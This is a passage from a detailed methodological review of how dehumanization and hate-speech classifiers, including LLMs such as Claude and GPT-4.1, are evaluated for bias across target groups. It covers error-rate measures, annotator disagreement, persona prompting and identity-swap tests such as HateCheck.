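A model with the same error rates for every group would have produced much the same pattern across these four groups as Mistral, Qwen and GPT-4.1 mini did. The three models' low scores for women, Muslims and trans people are therefore not good evidence of bias against those groups. However, their real error rates could still differ between groups, and the comparison covers only four of the ten groups.

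Claude's results are harder to reconcile with equal error rates. If its error rates were equal across groups, its F1 for women should have been more than 20 points below its F1 for Black people, but it was only slightly lower than for most groups. If the estimated shares are roughly right, something must have offset the expected gap, most likely a difference in Claude's error rates between the two groups.

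Suppose, for illustration, that Claude scored 0.80 for both women and Black people and caught 92% of the dehumanizing texts about each. Equal F1 and equal recall imply equal precision, in this case 0.71. An identity that Chouldechova published in 2017, and that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) restates, then fixes the false positive rate:

f = r × p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision

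Using the first estimates of the positive share, Claude would have a false positive rate of 14% for women and 75% for Black people, meaning it would treat those shares of ordinary insults and threats against each group as dehumanization. If its false positive rate for Black people were instead the overall 35%, a score of 0.80 would require a miss rate of about 21% instead of 8%. In either case, Claude's error rates would differ greatly between the two groups despite the even scores.

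The real difference may be smaller. Saffari and colleagues do not name Black people among the groups with unusually many errors of either kind, and their chart gives no numbers, so Claude's F1 for Black people may be well above 0.80. The estimated shares could also be wrong. Still, the model with the most even F1 scores may not have the most even error rates.

### Errors divided by all of a group's texts

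The positive share also affects the study's two error measures, since both are shares of all the texts about a group. "Recognition blindness" (misses) is p(1 − r) and "over-sensitivity" (false alarms) is (1 − p)f, where p is the positive share, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate. If two groups have the same r and f, the one with the higher positive share will appear to have more misses and fewer false alarms.

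The following figures assume that Claude's error rates for women and for Black people both equal its overall rates, and they use the first estimates of each group's positive share.

| | Women (p = 0.27) | Black people (p = 0.66) |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 8% | 8% |
| "Recognition blindness" | 2.2% | 5.4% |
| False positive rate | 35% | 35% |
| "Over-sensitivity" | 26% | 12% |

On the published measures, Claude would appear to miss dehumanization of Black people more than twice as often as dehumanization of women, and to raise more than twice as many false alarms about women as about Black people. Both differences come from the denominator used in each measure.

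The groups that stand out in the study may therefore be those with unusual shares of positive examples. In 2024, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often wrongly flagged speech about gay and trans people as dehumanizing, and more often missed dehumanization of refugees, immigrants and working-class people. Several of these groups stood out again for Claude or Mistral in the final version. Models from three companies could have learned similar prejudices from similar training data. But the shared source texts would also produce this pattern if people mostly compare refugees to swarms and disease and mostly insult gay people in other ways.

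With every prompt, GPT-3.5 missed texts that described people as "swarms" or their arrival as "like a plague". These are real mistakes regardless of the test set's make-up. To find out whether the model misses a larger share of dehumanizing texts about refugees than about other groups, one has to divide the misses for each group by the number of texts that dehumanize that group.

How often a model flags texts about a group is no better as a measure of bias. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) contrasts recall and the false positive rate, which are each calculated within one class, with the share of positive predictions, which depends on how many of the texts are actually positive. If Claude had the same error rates for both groups, it would flag about 50% of the texts about women and 73% of those about Black people, because a larger share of the texts about Black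 people are dehumanizing.

### Small groups and statistical significance

Saffari and colleagues used a binomial test to check whether each group's errors were statistically significant. The test calculates how likely the observed number of errors would be under an assumed error rate, which they set to zero. A model with a true error rate of zero never makes an error, so a single error is enough to reject that assumption. The test confirms that the models make errors on each group, but it doesn't compare one group with another.

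The study also gives Wilson intervals, which are a standard way to show the uncertainty in a proportion and work reasonably well for small samples. They are wide for groups of 20 to 50 texts. The table shows the 95% interval when a model gets 20% of a group's texts wrong.

| Texts in the group | Errors | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 8% to 42% |
| 50 | 10 | 11% to 33% |
| 385 | 77 | 16% to 24% |

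With 20 texts, the true error rate could be below 10% or above 40%. Recall is calculated from even fewer texts, because only the dehumanizing ones count towards it. If half of the 45 texts about South Asians are dehumanizing, recall for that group is based on about 22 texts.

If one group of 20 texts has two errors and another has six, their error rates are 10% and 30%. A 95% interval for the difference, built from the two Wilson intervals, runs from −5 to 43 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no difference, even though each group would pass the significance test described above. Checking whether the two separate intervals overlap is also unreliable, since they can overlap slightly even when the difference is significant.

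Choosing the worst groups after seeing the results makes the gaps look even larger. If a model had a true error rate of 20% for ten groups of 40 texts each, chance alone would typically produce a measured rate of about 10% for the best group and 30% for the worst. With 30 such groups, the worst would typically show about 33%. The 2024 version of the study charts the ten groups with the highest error ratios, which favors small groups because their rates vary most by chance. On a new sample of texts, many of these groups would probably score closer to the average.

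If researchers tested every pair among ten groups at the usual 5% significance level, about two of the 45 pairs would appear to differ even if none did. Researchers need to choose the comparisons in advance or use a stricter threshold.

### Summary measures exaggerate the gaps

Chance inflates most single-number measures of unfairness. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six of them, including the difference between the best and worst group, the average distance from the mean, and the variance. In simulations that divided 5,000 people into 5 to 150 groups, all six overstated the true differences, and the error grew as the groups became smaller and more numerous. One of the six closely resembles the average gap that Chen and colleagues use for hate speech classifiers.

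For the variance, the excess has a simple form. On average:

observed variance = true variance between groups + average sampling variance

An error rate e measured on n texts has a sampling variance of e(1 − e) / n. To estimate how much the groups' true error rates vary, Lum and colleagues subtract the average sampling variance from the variance of the measured rates, a correction that statisticians have used since the 1950s. If the result is negative, they set it to zero. Suppose the measured error rates of ten groups, each with 40 texts, have a variance of 0.0064, or a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. With error rates around 20%, the sampling variance is about 0.0040. That leaves 0.0024 for real differences, or a standard deviation of about 5 points.

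Researchers often use the bootstrap to put an interval around the corrected figure, repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing data and recalculating the result each time. Redrawing adds random variation to that already in the original sample, so they need a second correction, which brings the total subtracted to roughly twice the sampling variance. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people with identical true performance. In 1,000 runs, the 95% bootstrap intervals never contained the correct answer, zero, without the second correction. With the second correction, they contained it 99.7% of the time. In a simulation with real differences and equal group sizes, the interval contained the correct answer 15.4% of the time with no correction, 67.6% with one and 94.9% with both.

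The correction can make apparent differences between groups no longer clear. Lum and colleagues trained a model to predict from 1994 US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the test data, 86% of people were white and 0.9% were American Indian or Eskimo. The uncorrected measure showed clear differences in recall by race and by age, but after the correction, the intervals for both included zero. Like the dehumanization data, the census data had one large group and several tiny ones.

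A small measured gap is not reassuring. Lum and colleagues stress that a system with small gaps can still do harm, and in a small sample a serious problem may be as hard to detect as a minor one.

### A sounder way to compare groups

The confusion table for each group is the most useful thing researchers can publish, because readers can use its four counts to calculate any score and see how many texts lie behind it. Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, argue that the choices behind a comparison of groups influence its conclusions, and that documenting them better helps others interpret the results. Here, those choices include whether a text about Muslim women counts for one group or two, and whether "Subtle" counts as dehumanizing.

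Recall and the false positive rate are the natural scores to compare, because neither depends on the share of positives in the test set. *Balanced Accuracy* recommends averaging recall with the share of negatives that the model doesn't flag. On that measure, Claude scores 0.78 and Mistral 0.58 on the hate-only set, while flagging everything scores 0.50. The average is good for ranking models but poor for describing how they treat a group. A model with 95% recall and a 40% false positive rate gets the same average as one with 65% recall and a 10% false positive rate, although the second misses seven times as many attacks.

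Researchers who want to keep F1 can calculate it for every group as if the same share of texts were dehumanizing. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) describes how to do this by scaling the counts. Suppose a model catches 46 of 50 dehumanizing texts about women and wrongly flags 48 of 137 others. Its F1 is 0.64. Multiplying the counts for dehumanizing texts by 1.87 and the others by 0.68 makes the two classes equal in size without changing either error rate, and F1 rises to 0.81. This equals the "skew-insensitive" F1 in *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?* (2025), which is 2r / (1 + r + f), where r is the share of dehumanizing texts caught and f is the share of other texts wrongly flagged. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) gives a more general formula for a "calibrated" F1 that allows any fixed share. Scaling doesn't make up for a lack of data. If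 only eight texts dehumanize trans people, each one will have a large effect on the adjusted score.

A test set in which half the texts are dehumanizing is convenient for comparison but unrealistic for moderation. For the 2024 version of the study, Zhang, Harris and Moosavi had GPT-3.5 label 20,000 tweets related to Muslims, and it labeled 1,208 of them, or 6%, blatantly dehumanizing, some of them wrongly. With Claude's error rates on the general set, reducing the share of dehumanizing texts from one half to 5% would lower F1 from 0.85 to 0.27, and only 16% of flagged texts would be dehumanizing. The real figures would probably be better, because annotators wrote many of the test texts to look hateful and ordinary posts should cause fewer false alarms. A platform would need to measure the false positive rate for each group on its own posts.

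Equalizing the positive share removes one cause of a gap between groups. According to Pfohl and colleagues, it should remove the whole gap under label shift, where groups differ in their positive share but the texts within each class are alike, provided that the model doesn't use group membership. Neither condition is likely to hold exactly for dehumanizing speech. Writers may attack one group with open comparisons to insects and another with hints, and the text given to a language model includes the group's name. A gap that remains after the adjustment could come from harder texts or from the model's response to the name. Tests that keep the sentence fixed and change only the group named can help separate the two.

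Pfohl and colleagues propose a related check that leaves each group's positive share as it is. They reweight the whole test set to match the group, then compare the model's performance on the reweighted set with its performance on the group. For F1, this would mean calculating Claude's score on all the texts as if 27% were dehumanizing, which gives 0.64, and comparing that with its actual score for women. A large difference would show that the positive share alone can't account for the result. They also warn that bad models can pass such checks. A classifier that flags everything has the same error rates for all groups and would pass, so the comparison makes sense only for a model that can do the task.

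Each difference between groups then needs its own interval, and each group needs enough texts to make that interval informative. A study needs about 200 dehumanizing texts per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 90% and 80% recall. By the estimates above, Vidgen and colleagues' dataset contains that many about Black people but only about 50 about women and 42 about Muslims.

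Where collecting more texts is impractical, researchers can use data from the other groups to help estimate each group's error rate. Lum and colleagues point to random-effects models, which medical researchers use to combine trials of different sizes. In a simple version, the estimate for a group is a weighted average of its own error rate and the overall rate, with more weight on its own rate when the group has more texts. In the earlier example, the overall error rate is 20% and the true variance between groups is 0.0024. A group with 35% errors would get an estimate of about 26% if it had 40 texts and about 33% if it had 385. The method keeps a few chance errors from giving a small group the highest estimated error rate. It also lowers the estimate for a small group whose true error rate is high, so researchers should publish the original counts as well.

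## What human annotators count as dehumanizing

The calculations so far treat the human labels as correct. Each miss or false alarm is a disagreement between a model and the annotators, who often disagreed with one another. In October 2025, Assenmacher and colleagues published a dataset of 16,000 Twitter and Reddit posts, half in English and half in German, each labelled by three crowd workers. The workers agreed fairly well about comparisons with animals and much less well about most other forms of dehumanization. That matters for scores by group, because writers don't dehumanize every group in the same way.

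### Choosing 16,000 posts

Dehumanizing posts are rare in a random sample, so Assenmacher and colleagues searched for likely ones. From posts written between 2013 and 2023, they kept those that named a group on their list or used a word like "they" or "those". They then looked for posts close in meaning to sentences from psychologists' questionnaires (with the name of a group filled in), sentences from older datasets, including that of Vidgen and colleagues, and sentences written by Meta's Llama 3.1. The search produced about 500,000 candidates. For explicit animal comparisons, annotators confirmed 54% of the candidates found with questionnaire sentences but only 16% of those found with sentences from older datasets.

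The list of groups limits what this data can be used to test. In English, it has words for Jewish people, Black people, women, trans people, immigrants, disabled people, several nationalities and the two main American parties. It has no word for Muslims and no general word for men. Posts about Muslims could still get in through "they" or "Arabs", but there may be few. The published model scores are broken down by form of dehumanization, not by target group.

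Annotators decided whether each post was offensive, then highlighted any dehumanizing words and the people those words referred to. For half the posts in each language, they looked for explicit comparisons with animals, diseases, objects or subhuman creatures such as monsters. For the other half, they looked for implicit forms, such as calling people immoral, irrational, passive or interchangeable.

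Under these rules, a complaint that some women have no morals is dehumanizing, although an annotator using the categories of Vidgen and colleagues would probably have labeled it derogation.

### Agreement by category

Assenmacher and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how often annotators disagreed with how often they would have disagreed by chance:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

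Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

| What annotators marked | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with an animal | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Comparison with a disease | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Comparison with an object | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Comparison with a subhuman creature | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| All implicit forms together | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Unintelligent | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| Lacking morals | 0.33 | 0.37 |
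| Irrational | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Interchangeable | 0.10 | 0.14 |

For explicit dehumanization in English as a whole, where alpha was 0.39, an estimated 44% of the labels rested on a two-to-one vote, so replacing one annotator could have reversed many of them. This assumes that individual annotators said yes about as often as the majority did, which was on about 40% of posts. Two annotators would then disagree by chance on 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% of posts, and an alpha of 0.39 means that they actually disagreed on about 29%. In a two-to-one vote, two of the three possible pairs of annotators disagree, so the share of split votes is one and a half times 29%, or about 44%.

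However, alpha can be low for rare categories even when annotators agree on most posts. If annotators mark only 5% of posts as treating people as interchangeable, they would disagree on 9.5% of posts by chance. If they actually disagreed on 8.5%, alpha would be only 0.1. Some of the lowest values in the table may be partly due to how rarely annotators used the category.

Carelessness explains only part of the disagreement. When three of the researchers labelled the test posts themselves, they initially agreed about as well as the crowd workers had, and they needed several rounds of discussion to settle on final labels. In *A Dataset for the Detection of Dehumanizing Language* (Engelmann, Trolle and Hardmeier, 2024), two annotators also disagreed when labelling 918 passages from political forums and film subtitles. Their alpha was 0.48 on the first 600 passages and, after they discussed their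 differences, 0.49 on the rest.

Short posts often lack the context readers need. Assenmacher and colleagues mention one, "they're actually maggots over there", that could be about people or insects. Engelmann and colleagues describe a passage about "Newslime" that makes sense only to someone who knows that Gavin Newsom was governor of California.

### What models learned from the labels

Assenmacher and colleagues compared 14 methods on test sets of 800 posts for each form, using labels the researchers had agreed on. In English, Llama 3.1 70B, fine-tuned on the crowd workers' labels, had the highest average F1 over the four forms, at 0.77. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.76 after the same training, and HateBERT, an older and smaller model built to detect abusive language, reached 0.74. GPT-4.1 reached 0.73 with examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning. All these models are now old,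 and newer ones may do better.

These averages combine forms of dehumanization that annotators confirmed at very different rates. For explicit mechanistic dehumanization, they confirmed at most 22% of the candidates from any search method. If 22% of a test set were positive, flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.36. For implicit mechanistic dehumanization, they confirmed 40% to 65%, and flagging everything would give an F1 between 0.57 and 0.79. GPT-4.1's best F1 from instructions alone, 0.72 on the implicit mechanistic form, falls within that range, so it is less impressive than it looks.

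The errors also differed by form of dehumanization. For explicit mechanistic dehumanization, most of the fine-tuned models' errors were missed cases, particularly posts that sexually objectified women. The models also missed posts calling people scum or filth, which the crowd workers had more often treated as comparisons with subhuman creatures than with objects.

When checking for implicit dehumanization, the models wrongly flagged counter-speech, which repeats a stereotype to reject it. In one such post, the writer described poor people as living off hard-working Americans, then added a sarcastic "Yeah, right". When checking for explicit dehumanization, the models wrongly flagged a post containing "Chinese Virus", which can be read as an attack on Chinese people or as a political remark about where the virus came from. They handled literal mentions of animals better, correctly ignoring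 a post about the sexes of earthworms.

### Different groups, different images

Some evidence suggests that the form of dehumanization depends on the group. Engelmann and colleagues analysed 565,304 passages using word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that words used in similar contexts are close together. Words for gay, lesbian, queer and transsexual people were closer to words of moral disgust than "American" was, but not significantly closer to words for animals. Words for several ethnic and national groups, including Africans, Mexicans and Chinese people, were closer to words for animals than "American" was, but not significantly closer to words of moral disgust.

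Mentioning people alongside animals doesn't prove that a passage is dehumanizing. One passage that Engelmann and colleagues quote objects to cruelty toward both, saying that cruelty is cruelty whether the victim is a chicken or a malnourished member of an ethnic group.

*When People are Floods* (Mendelsohn and Budak, 2025) is a more detailed study of seven metaphors for immigrants: animals, vermin, parasites, water, physical pressure, commodities and war. Crowd workers labelled 1,600 tweets, with about eight people judging each, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.32. The two researchers had reached 0.67 on a trial set of 80 tweets, so a shared and practised understanding of the instructions may have helped.

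To detect the metaphors automatically, Mendelsohn and Budak asked a language model to list the metaphorical words in each tweet, and also measured how closely the tweet resembled sentences such as "they flood in". They counted a tweet as positive if at least 30% of annotators saw the metaphor in it. They evaluated the method using the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive tweet gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

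| Metaphor for immigrants | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o plus sentence similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Animals | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Parasites | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| War | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Vermin | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Commodities | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Physical pressure | 0.60 | 0.65 |

The target group is the same in every row, so bias for or against a particular group can't explain the differences. Vermin is the textbook example of a dehumanizing metaphor, yet GPT-4o alone did little better than guessing at detecting it. It detected water metaphors best, but these don't clearly fit any of the explicit categories of Assenmacher and colleagues. A tweet about a flood of immigrants doesn't liken them to an animal, a monster, a disease or a machine, so annotators following those rules could leave it unmarked.

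*A Multidimensional Computational Analysis of Dehumanization in Incel Discourse* (Baes, Raszewski and colleagues, 2026) complicates the common assumption that dehumanizing women means treating them as objects. Psychologists have studied mechanistic dehumanization mostly by looking at the objectification of women, and the missed posts in the previous section fit the assumption. The study covers 10.3 million posts from a misogynistic forum for "incels", men who define themselves by their inability to find a partner. It compares 60 terms for women with 39 terms for men on negative evaluation, moral disgust, likeness to animals, denial of mind and denial of agency.

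On the last four measures combined, the terms for women scored 0.10 standard deviations higher than the terms for men. The difference was significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.033), and none of the four measures alone reliably separated the terms for women from those for men. The forum's users also dehumanize men, including themselves. Baes and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of the forum's metaphors in which 52% of the dehumanizing ones were about women, 27% about incels and 21% about other men.

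The finding doesn't rule out sizeable differences, since the 95% interval for moral disgust runs from −0.14 to 0.62 standard deviations. The method also averages over the contexts in which a term appears and doesn't measure what is dehumanizing about the term itself, such as the suggestion of an android in "femoid", which incels often use instead of "woman". Because the study compares women only with men on one forum, it doesn't show whether people objectify women more than they objectify migrants.

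### Unequal recall without unequal treatment

If groups do attract different forms of dehumanization, a model can have unequal recall across groups even when it treats similar posts the same way. In an invented example, a model catches 90% of animal comparisons and 60% of objectifying posts, whoever the target is. If animal comparisons made up 80% of dehumanizing posts about migrants but only 30% of those about women, and the rest were objectifying, the model would catch 84% of the posts about migrants and 69% of those about women.

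| Per 100 dehumanizing posts | Migrants | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Animal comparisons caught | 72 of 80 | 27 of 30 |
| Objectifying posts caught | 12 of 20 | 42 of 70 |
| Recall if both forms count | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Recall if only animal comparisons count | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Correct detections counted as false alarms under the narrow definition | 12 | 42 |

Adjusting for the share of posts labelled dehumanizing would not remove the 15-point gap. Researchers would have to compare recall separately for each form of dehumanization, which would require several times as many labelled posts.

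With the narrow definition, the gap in recall disappears because most of the abuse of women is no longer counted. The 42 objectifying posts that the model catches become false alarms, so it appears oversensitive to posts about women. A researcher who then tuned the model to reduce those false alarms would make it worse at detecting abuse of women. The Vidgen dataset probably leans towards explicit comparisons, so the same problem could affect the results for the ten target groups in Saffari and colleagues' study. Nobody has published a breakdown by form of dehumanization that would show whether it does.

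Unreliable labels can have a similar effect. If 5% of the animal comparisons and 20% of the implicit cases that annotators labeled dehumanizing in a test set are not, a perfect model would score 95% recall on the animal comparisons and 80% on the implicit cases. The model would then appear worse at detecting dehumanizing speech against a group that writers mostly attack by implication.

Studies also differ on whether to count dehumanizing language that the writer doesn't endorse. Assenmacher and colleagues told annotators to mark a comparison only if the post endorsed it, and Engelmann and colleagues left out passages that only report someone else's dehumanizing words. Mendelsohn and Budak told annotators to judge the language and ignore the writer's stance towards immigration. As a result, some of the liberal tweets with the highest metaphor scores quote politicians to criticize them, or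 lament that the authorities hunt and cage immigrants "like animals". Mendelsohn and Budak include such tweets on purpose, because repeating a metaphor may reinforce it even when the writer is sympathetic.

### Annotators from the group under attack

About 76% of the people who labelled the English posts for Assenmacher and colleagues were white, and 13% were Black. If the researchers assigned posts at random, roughly two thirds of the posts about Black people had no Black annotator, and only about 5% had two or more, enough to decide the vote. Of the 617 people who labelled immigration tweets for Mendelsohn and Budak, 45 were immigrants. The labels on posts about either group therefore mostly reflect the opinions of people outside it.

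Most research on whether that changes the labels covers hate speech in general. Much of the evidence comes from a dataset described in *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022), for which 11,143 people labelled 50,070 comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter. They answered ten questions about each comment, including one about dehumanization. The corpus records which of 42 subgroups a comment targets and which groups the annotator belongs to. Sachdeva and colleagues also estimated how strict each annotator was, to distinguish those who are generally severe from those reacting to a particular kind of comment.

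A companion study, *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022), found that annotators were more likely to see elements of hate speech in comments targeting their own racial identity. The study used item response theory, a family of statistical methods developed for the similar problem of separating the difficulty of an exam question from the ability of the student.

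The pattern isn't universal. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) reports significant differences between annotators from the target group and other annotators for 16 of 29 social attributes, with older people and Mormons among the clearest cases. Overall, annotators had a mild tendency to see more hate against their own group than outsiders did, which the study calls overestimation. That term assumes the outsiders' labels are correct, but the same data could also mean that outsiders underestimate the hate, perhaps because they don't recognize coded insults. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022), a related study of toxic comments, argues that raters who identify with the people being discussed give more nuanced ratings than randomly chosen raters.

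In *From Self to Other*, Piot and Parapar (2026) used the Measuring Hate Speech data to compare the majority label from a group's annotators with the majority label from all other annotators. Cohen's kappa between Black annotators and the others was 0.67 for comments targeting Black people and 0.47 for other comments. Agreement between women and the other annotators was instead lower for comments targeting women (0.37) than for other comments (0.53). The labels on comments targeting women may therefore depend more on who labels them.

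Piot and Parapar call these changes "in-group sensitivity", but kappa measures only agreement, not which side labeled more comments as hateful. Kappa also depends on the share of comments labeled hateful. Comments about Black people may include more clear cases, such as well-known slurs, that everyone labels the same way.

### Models told to adopt an identity

Recruiting enough annotators from every group is expensive, and some researchers have asked language models to stand in for them. Piot and Parapar told three open models to adopt an identity, such as that of a woman or a Christian, and judge whether comments were hate speech. The table shows Cohen's kappa between the judgments of paired groups, for real annotators and for each model answering under the two identities.

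| Pair | Humans | Llama 3.1 8B | Nemo 12B | Qwen 3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.14 |
| White and Black | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| Christian and atheist | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Liberal and conservative | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Straight and gay | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.29 |

The human groups agreed well, partly because the researchers removed all "unsure" answers. Llama exaggerated the differences between groups, most of all between Christians and atheists. Nemo, a model from Mistral and NVIDIA, came close to the human figures for every pair except liberals and conservatives.

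However, two imitations can agree with each other and still misrepresent the people they imitate. When Nemo was instructed to answer as someone with a particular identity, its kappa with the overall human majority was between −0.04 and −0.02, no better than chance. Without an identity, on a smaller set of comments, its kappa was between 0.53 and 0.71. Either the instruction badly disrupted its judgement or something went wrong in collecting its answers. In either case, Nemo's resemblance to the human pattern is poor evidence that it can represent anyone.

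Llama did better when Piot and Parapar asked it to predict how another group would react. When it answered as a woman, its kappa with the men's majority verdict was 0.03. When they asked it, still as a woman, how men would judge the comments, kappa rose to 0.43. But its predictions for men and women then agreed at 0.86, compared with 0.65 for real men and women. Llama became better at predicting the general verdict but lost some of the difference between the groups, which the identities were meant to capture.

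Jradi, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2026) also found that giving a model a demographic identity lowered its confidence without bringing its answers closer to people's. In *Are you sure?*, Urbinati, Lai and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models against the labels of women and non-white annotators, and found that some predicted minority annotators' labels accurately but with low confidence. A platform that acts only on confident predictions could therefore neglect those annotators' judgements even when its model predicts them correctly.

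### Accusations that only fit a human

Annotators may also disagree because the concept itself is in dispute. Harriet Over (2021), in *Seven Challenges for the Dehumanization Hypothesis*, questions whether people who compare others to rats or lice really see them as less than human, and whether seeing them this way exposes them to harm. Over argues that even in the standard extreme examples, the victims are not treated like nonhuman things. Propagandists deny them some human qualities but attribute others to them, often distinctly human vices, as when they accuse them of treason or of plotting to control the banks.

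In Haslam's theory, moral sensibility is one of the qualities that separate people from animals, so describing a group as dishonest denies its members part of their humanity. That is why Assenmacher and colleagues count "lacking morals" as implicit animalistic dehumanization. By Over's argument, accusing a group of dishonesty treats its members as human, because only a being that understands honesty can be dishonest. Two careful annotators could therefore give the same post opposite labels, each supported by a respectable theory.

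Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021), replying to Over in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, say that Over attacks a "straw man" and ignores much of the evidence. In their view, dehumanization means seeing people as lacking humanness to some degree, so a propagandist can consider a group cunning and still regard its members as less human than his own group. Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2021), in *Commentary on Over (2021)*, also think that Over exaggerates what the theory claims, but they welcome the questions Over raises. They suggest thinking of humanity as a category built around a prototype, in which case some people can seem better examples of it than others.

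Treating dehumanization as a matter of degree answers the objection that human vices refute the theory, but it makes instructions for annotators harder to write. A yes-or-no label then requires a cut-off, and each annotator may choose a different one. Comparisons with animals are easier to label than accusations of immorality or coldness because the wording itself provides a cut-off. A test that includes such accusations will partly measure whether the model uses the same cut-off as its annotators.

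Rating scales avoid some of this. In the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, annotators rated dehumanization from 0 to 4, and according to Assenmacher and colleagues, 2,476 comments averaged 3 or more. An even split across 42 subgroups would give each about 59 comments, though the real distribution is surely uneven. Jradi and colleagues had language models judge each comment's attributes separately and combined the answers into a continuous hate speech score. Their best version explained up to 71% of the variation in the human-based scores and did better than asking a model directly for a verdict.

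## The same sentence with the target group swapped

Texts about women and texts about Muslims differ in how many are dehumanizing, which images the writers use and how strictly annotators judge them, so a gap between a model's scores on the two groups may have little to do with the model. In an identity swap, researchers remove these differences by changing only the name of the group in a sentence and comparing the classifier's answers. In an early example, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) reported in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* that a toxicity classifier rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" only 2%. They call a classifier counterfactually fair if its scores for a sentence and all its swapped versions stay within a chosen margin of each other.

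A classifier can pass this test and still have unequal recall across groups, because writers attack different groups in different ways. The swap measures how a group's name affects the model's output, but not how well the model detects the dehumanizing speech people write about that group.

### HateCheck

Most identity swaps for hate speech use HateCheck, a set of short English test sentences. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote them after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organizations that deal with online hate. HateCheck has 29 functional tests, an idea from software engineering in which each test checks one ability. Eighteen contain hateful sentences, such as threats or insults with misspelled words, and eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble them. Most sentences come from templates with a blank for the group,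 which the researchers filled in with women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants.

Five trained annotators checked every sentence. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers dropped the sentence and every other sentence from the same template, so that no group lost more sentences than another. That left 3,728 sentences.

HateCheck covers hate speech in general, and only one of its tests is specifically about dehumanization. Four others include sentences that bear on it.

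| Test | Example | HateCheck's label |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit dehumanization | "... are scum", "... are a pest" | Hateful |
| Implicit derogation | "... belong in a zoo" | Hateful |
| Missing letters | "... are a cancr" | Hateful |
| Quoting hate to condemn it | "Statements like '... are scum' are deeply hurtful" | Not hateful |
| Abuse of groups outside the definition | "Artists are parasites to our society" | Not hateful |

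The label in the last row follows from HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which covers only protected groups. The sentence about artists is dehumanizing, so a test for dehumanization could not use HateCheck's labels unchanged.

Röttger and colleagues tested the sentences on two versions of BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, each trained on a different collection of tweets. One correctly classified 35% of the sentences about women, compared with 69% to 74% for each of the other groups. The other version did worst on sentences about disabled people (37%), followed by women (52%). Since the two versions had the same design, the difference probably came from their training data. They also tested two commercial services, which were almost equally accurate for all seven groups.

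### Excess error

In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (November 2026), Wenchang Wang and Yue Song repeated the comparison with four current language models: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. All four come from Chinese companies and are suited to labelling large amounts of text. Wang and Song prompted each model for a verdict of "hateful" or "non-hateful", a confidence score and a brief reason.

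Wang and Song used the 421 templates that exist in the same form for all seven groups, 325 of them hateful and 96 not. For each group they calculated an excess error:

excess error = average over templates of (error for this group − mean error for the other six groups)

An error counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0. The result is an excess miss rate on hateful templates and an excess false positive rate on the others. Hy4 labeled the hateful template "I really can't stand ... like you" as non-hateful when the blank was filled with "women" and as hateful for the other six groups.

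| Group in the sentence | Error | Mean error for the other six | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Each of the other groups | 0 | 1/6 | −1/6 |

Averaged over 325 templates, this template adds 0.31 percentage points to the excess for women and subtracts 0.05 points from the excess for each other group. A sentence so difficult that the model misses all seven versions doesn't change any group's excess, and neither does one that the model always gets right. The method also gives every group the same share of positive examples, which removes the distortion that affects F1.

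The seven differences always add up to zero, so if a model often misses attacks on one group, the other groups will get small negative figures even if the model detects attacks on them at a fairly normal rate.

### Women and immigrants

The table gives the excess miss rates in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last column follows because the seven figures add up to zero.

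| Model | Women | Immigrants | Average of the other five groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 | +8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) | +2.9 (1.0 to 5.1) | −2.2 |
| DeepSeek | +4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) | +0.8 (−0.6 to 2.3) | −1.0 |
| GLM | +1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) | −0.2 (−1.0 to 0.7) | −0.3 |
| MiniMax | +0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) | −0.2 (−0.4 to 0.0) | −0.1 |

Wang and Song found no clear excess of misses for trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people or Muslims. The published figures for Hy4 are consistent with 32 misses in 325 hateful sentences about women (9.8%), 17 about immigrants (5.2%) and about 13 for the other five groups combined (0.8% each). Hy4 caught about nine in ten hateful sentences about women, but missed them roughly twelve times as often as those about the other five groups.

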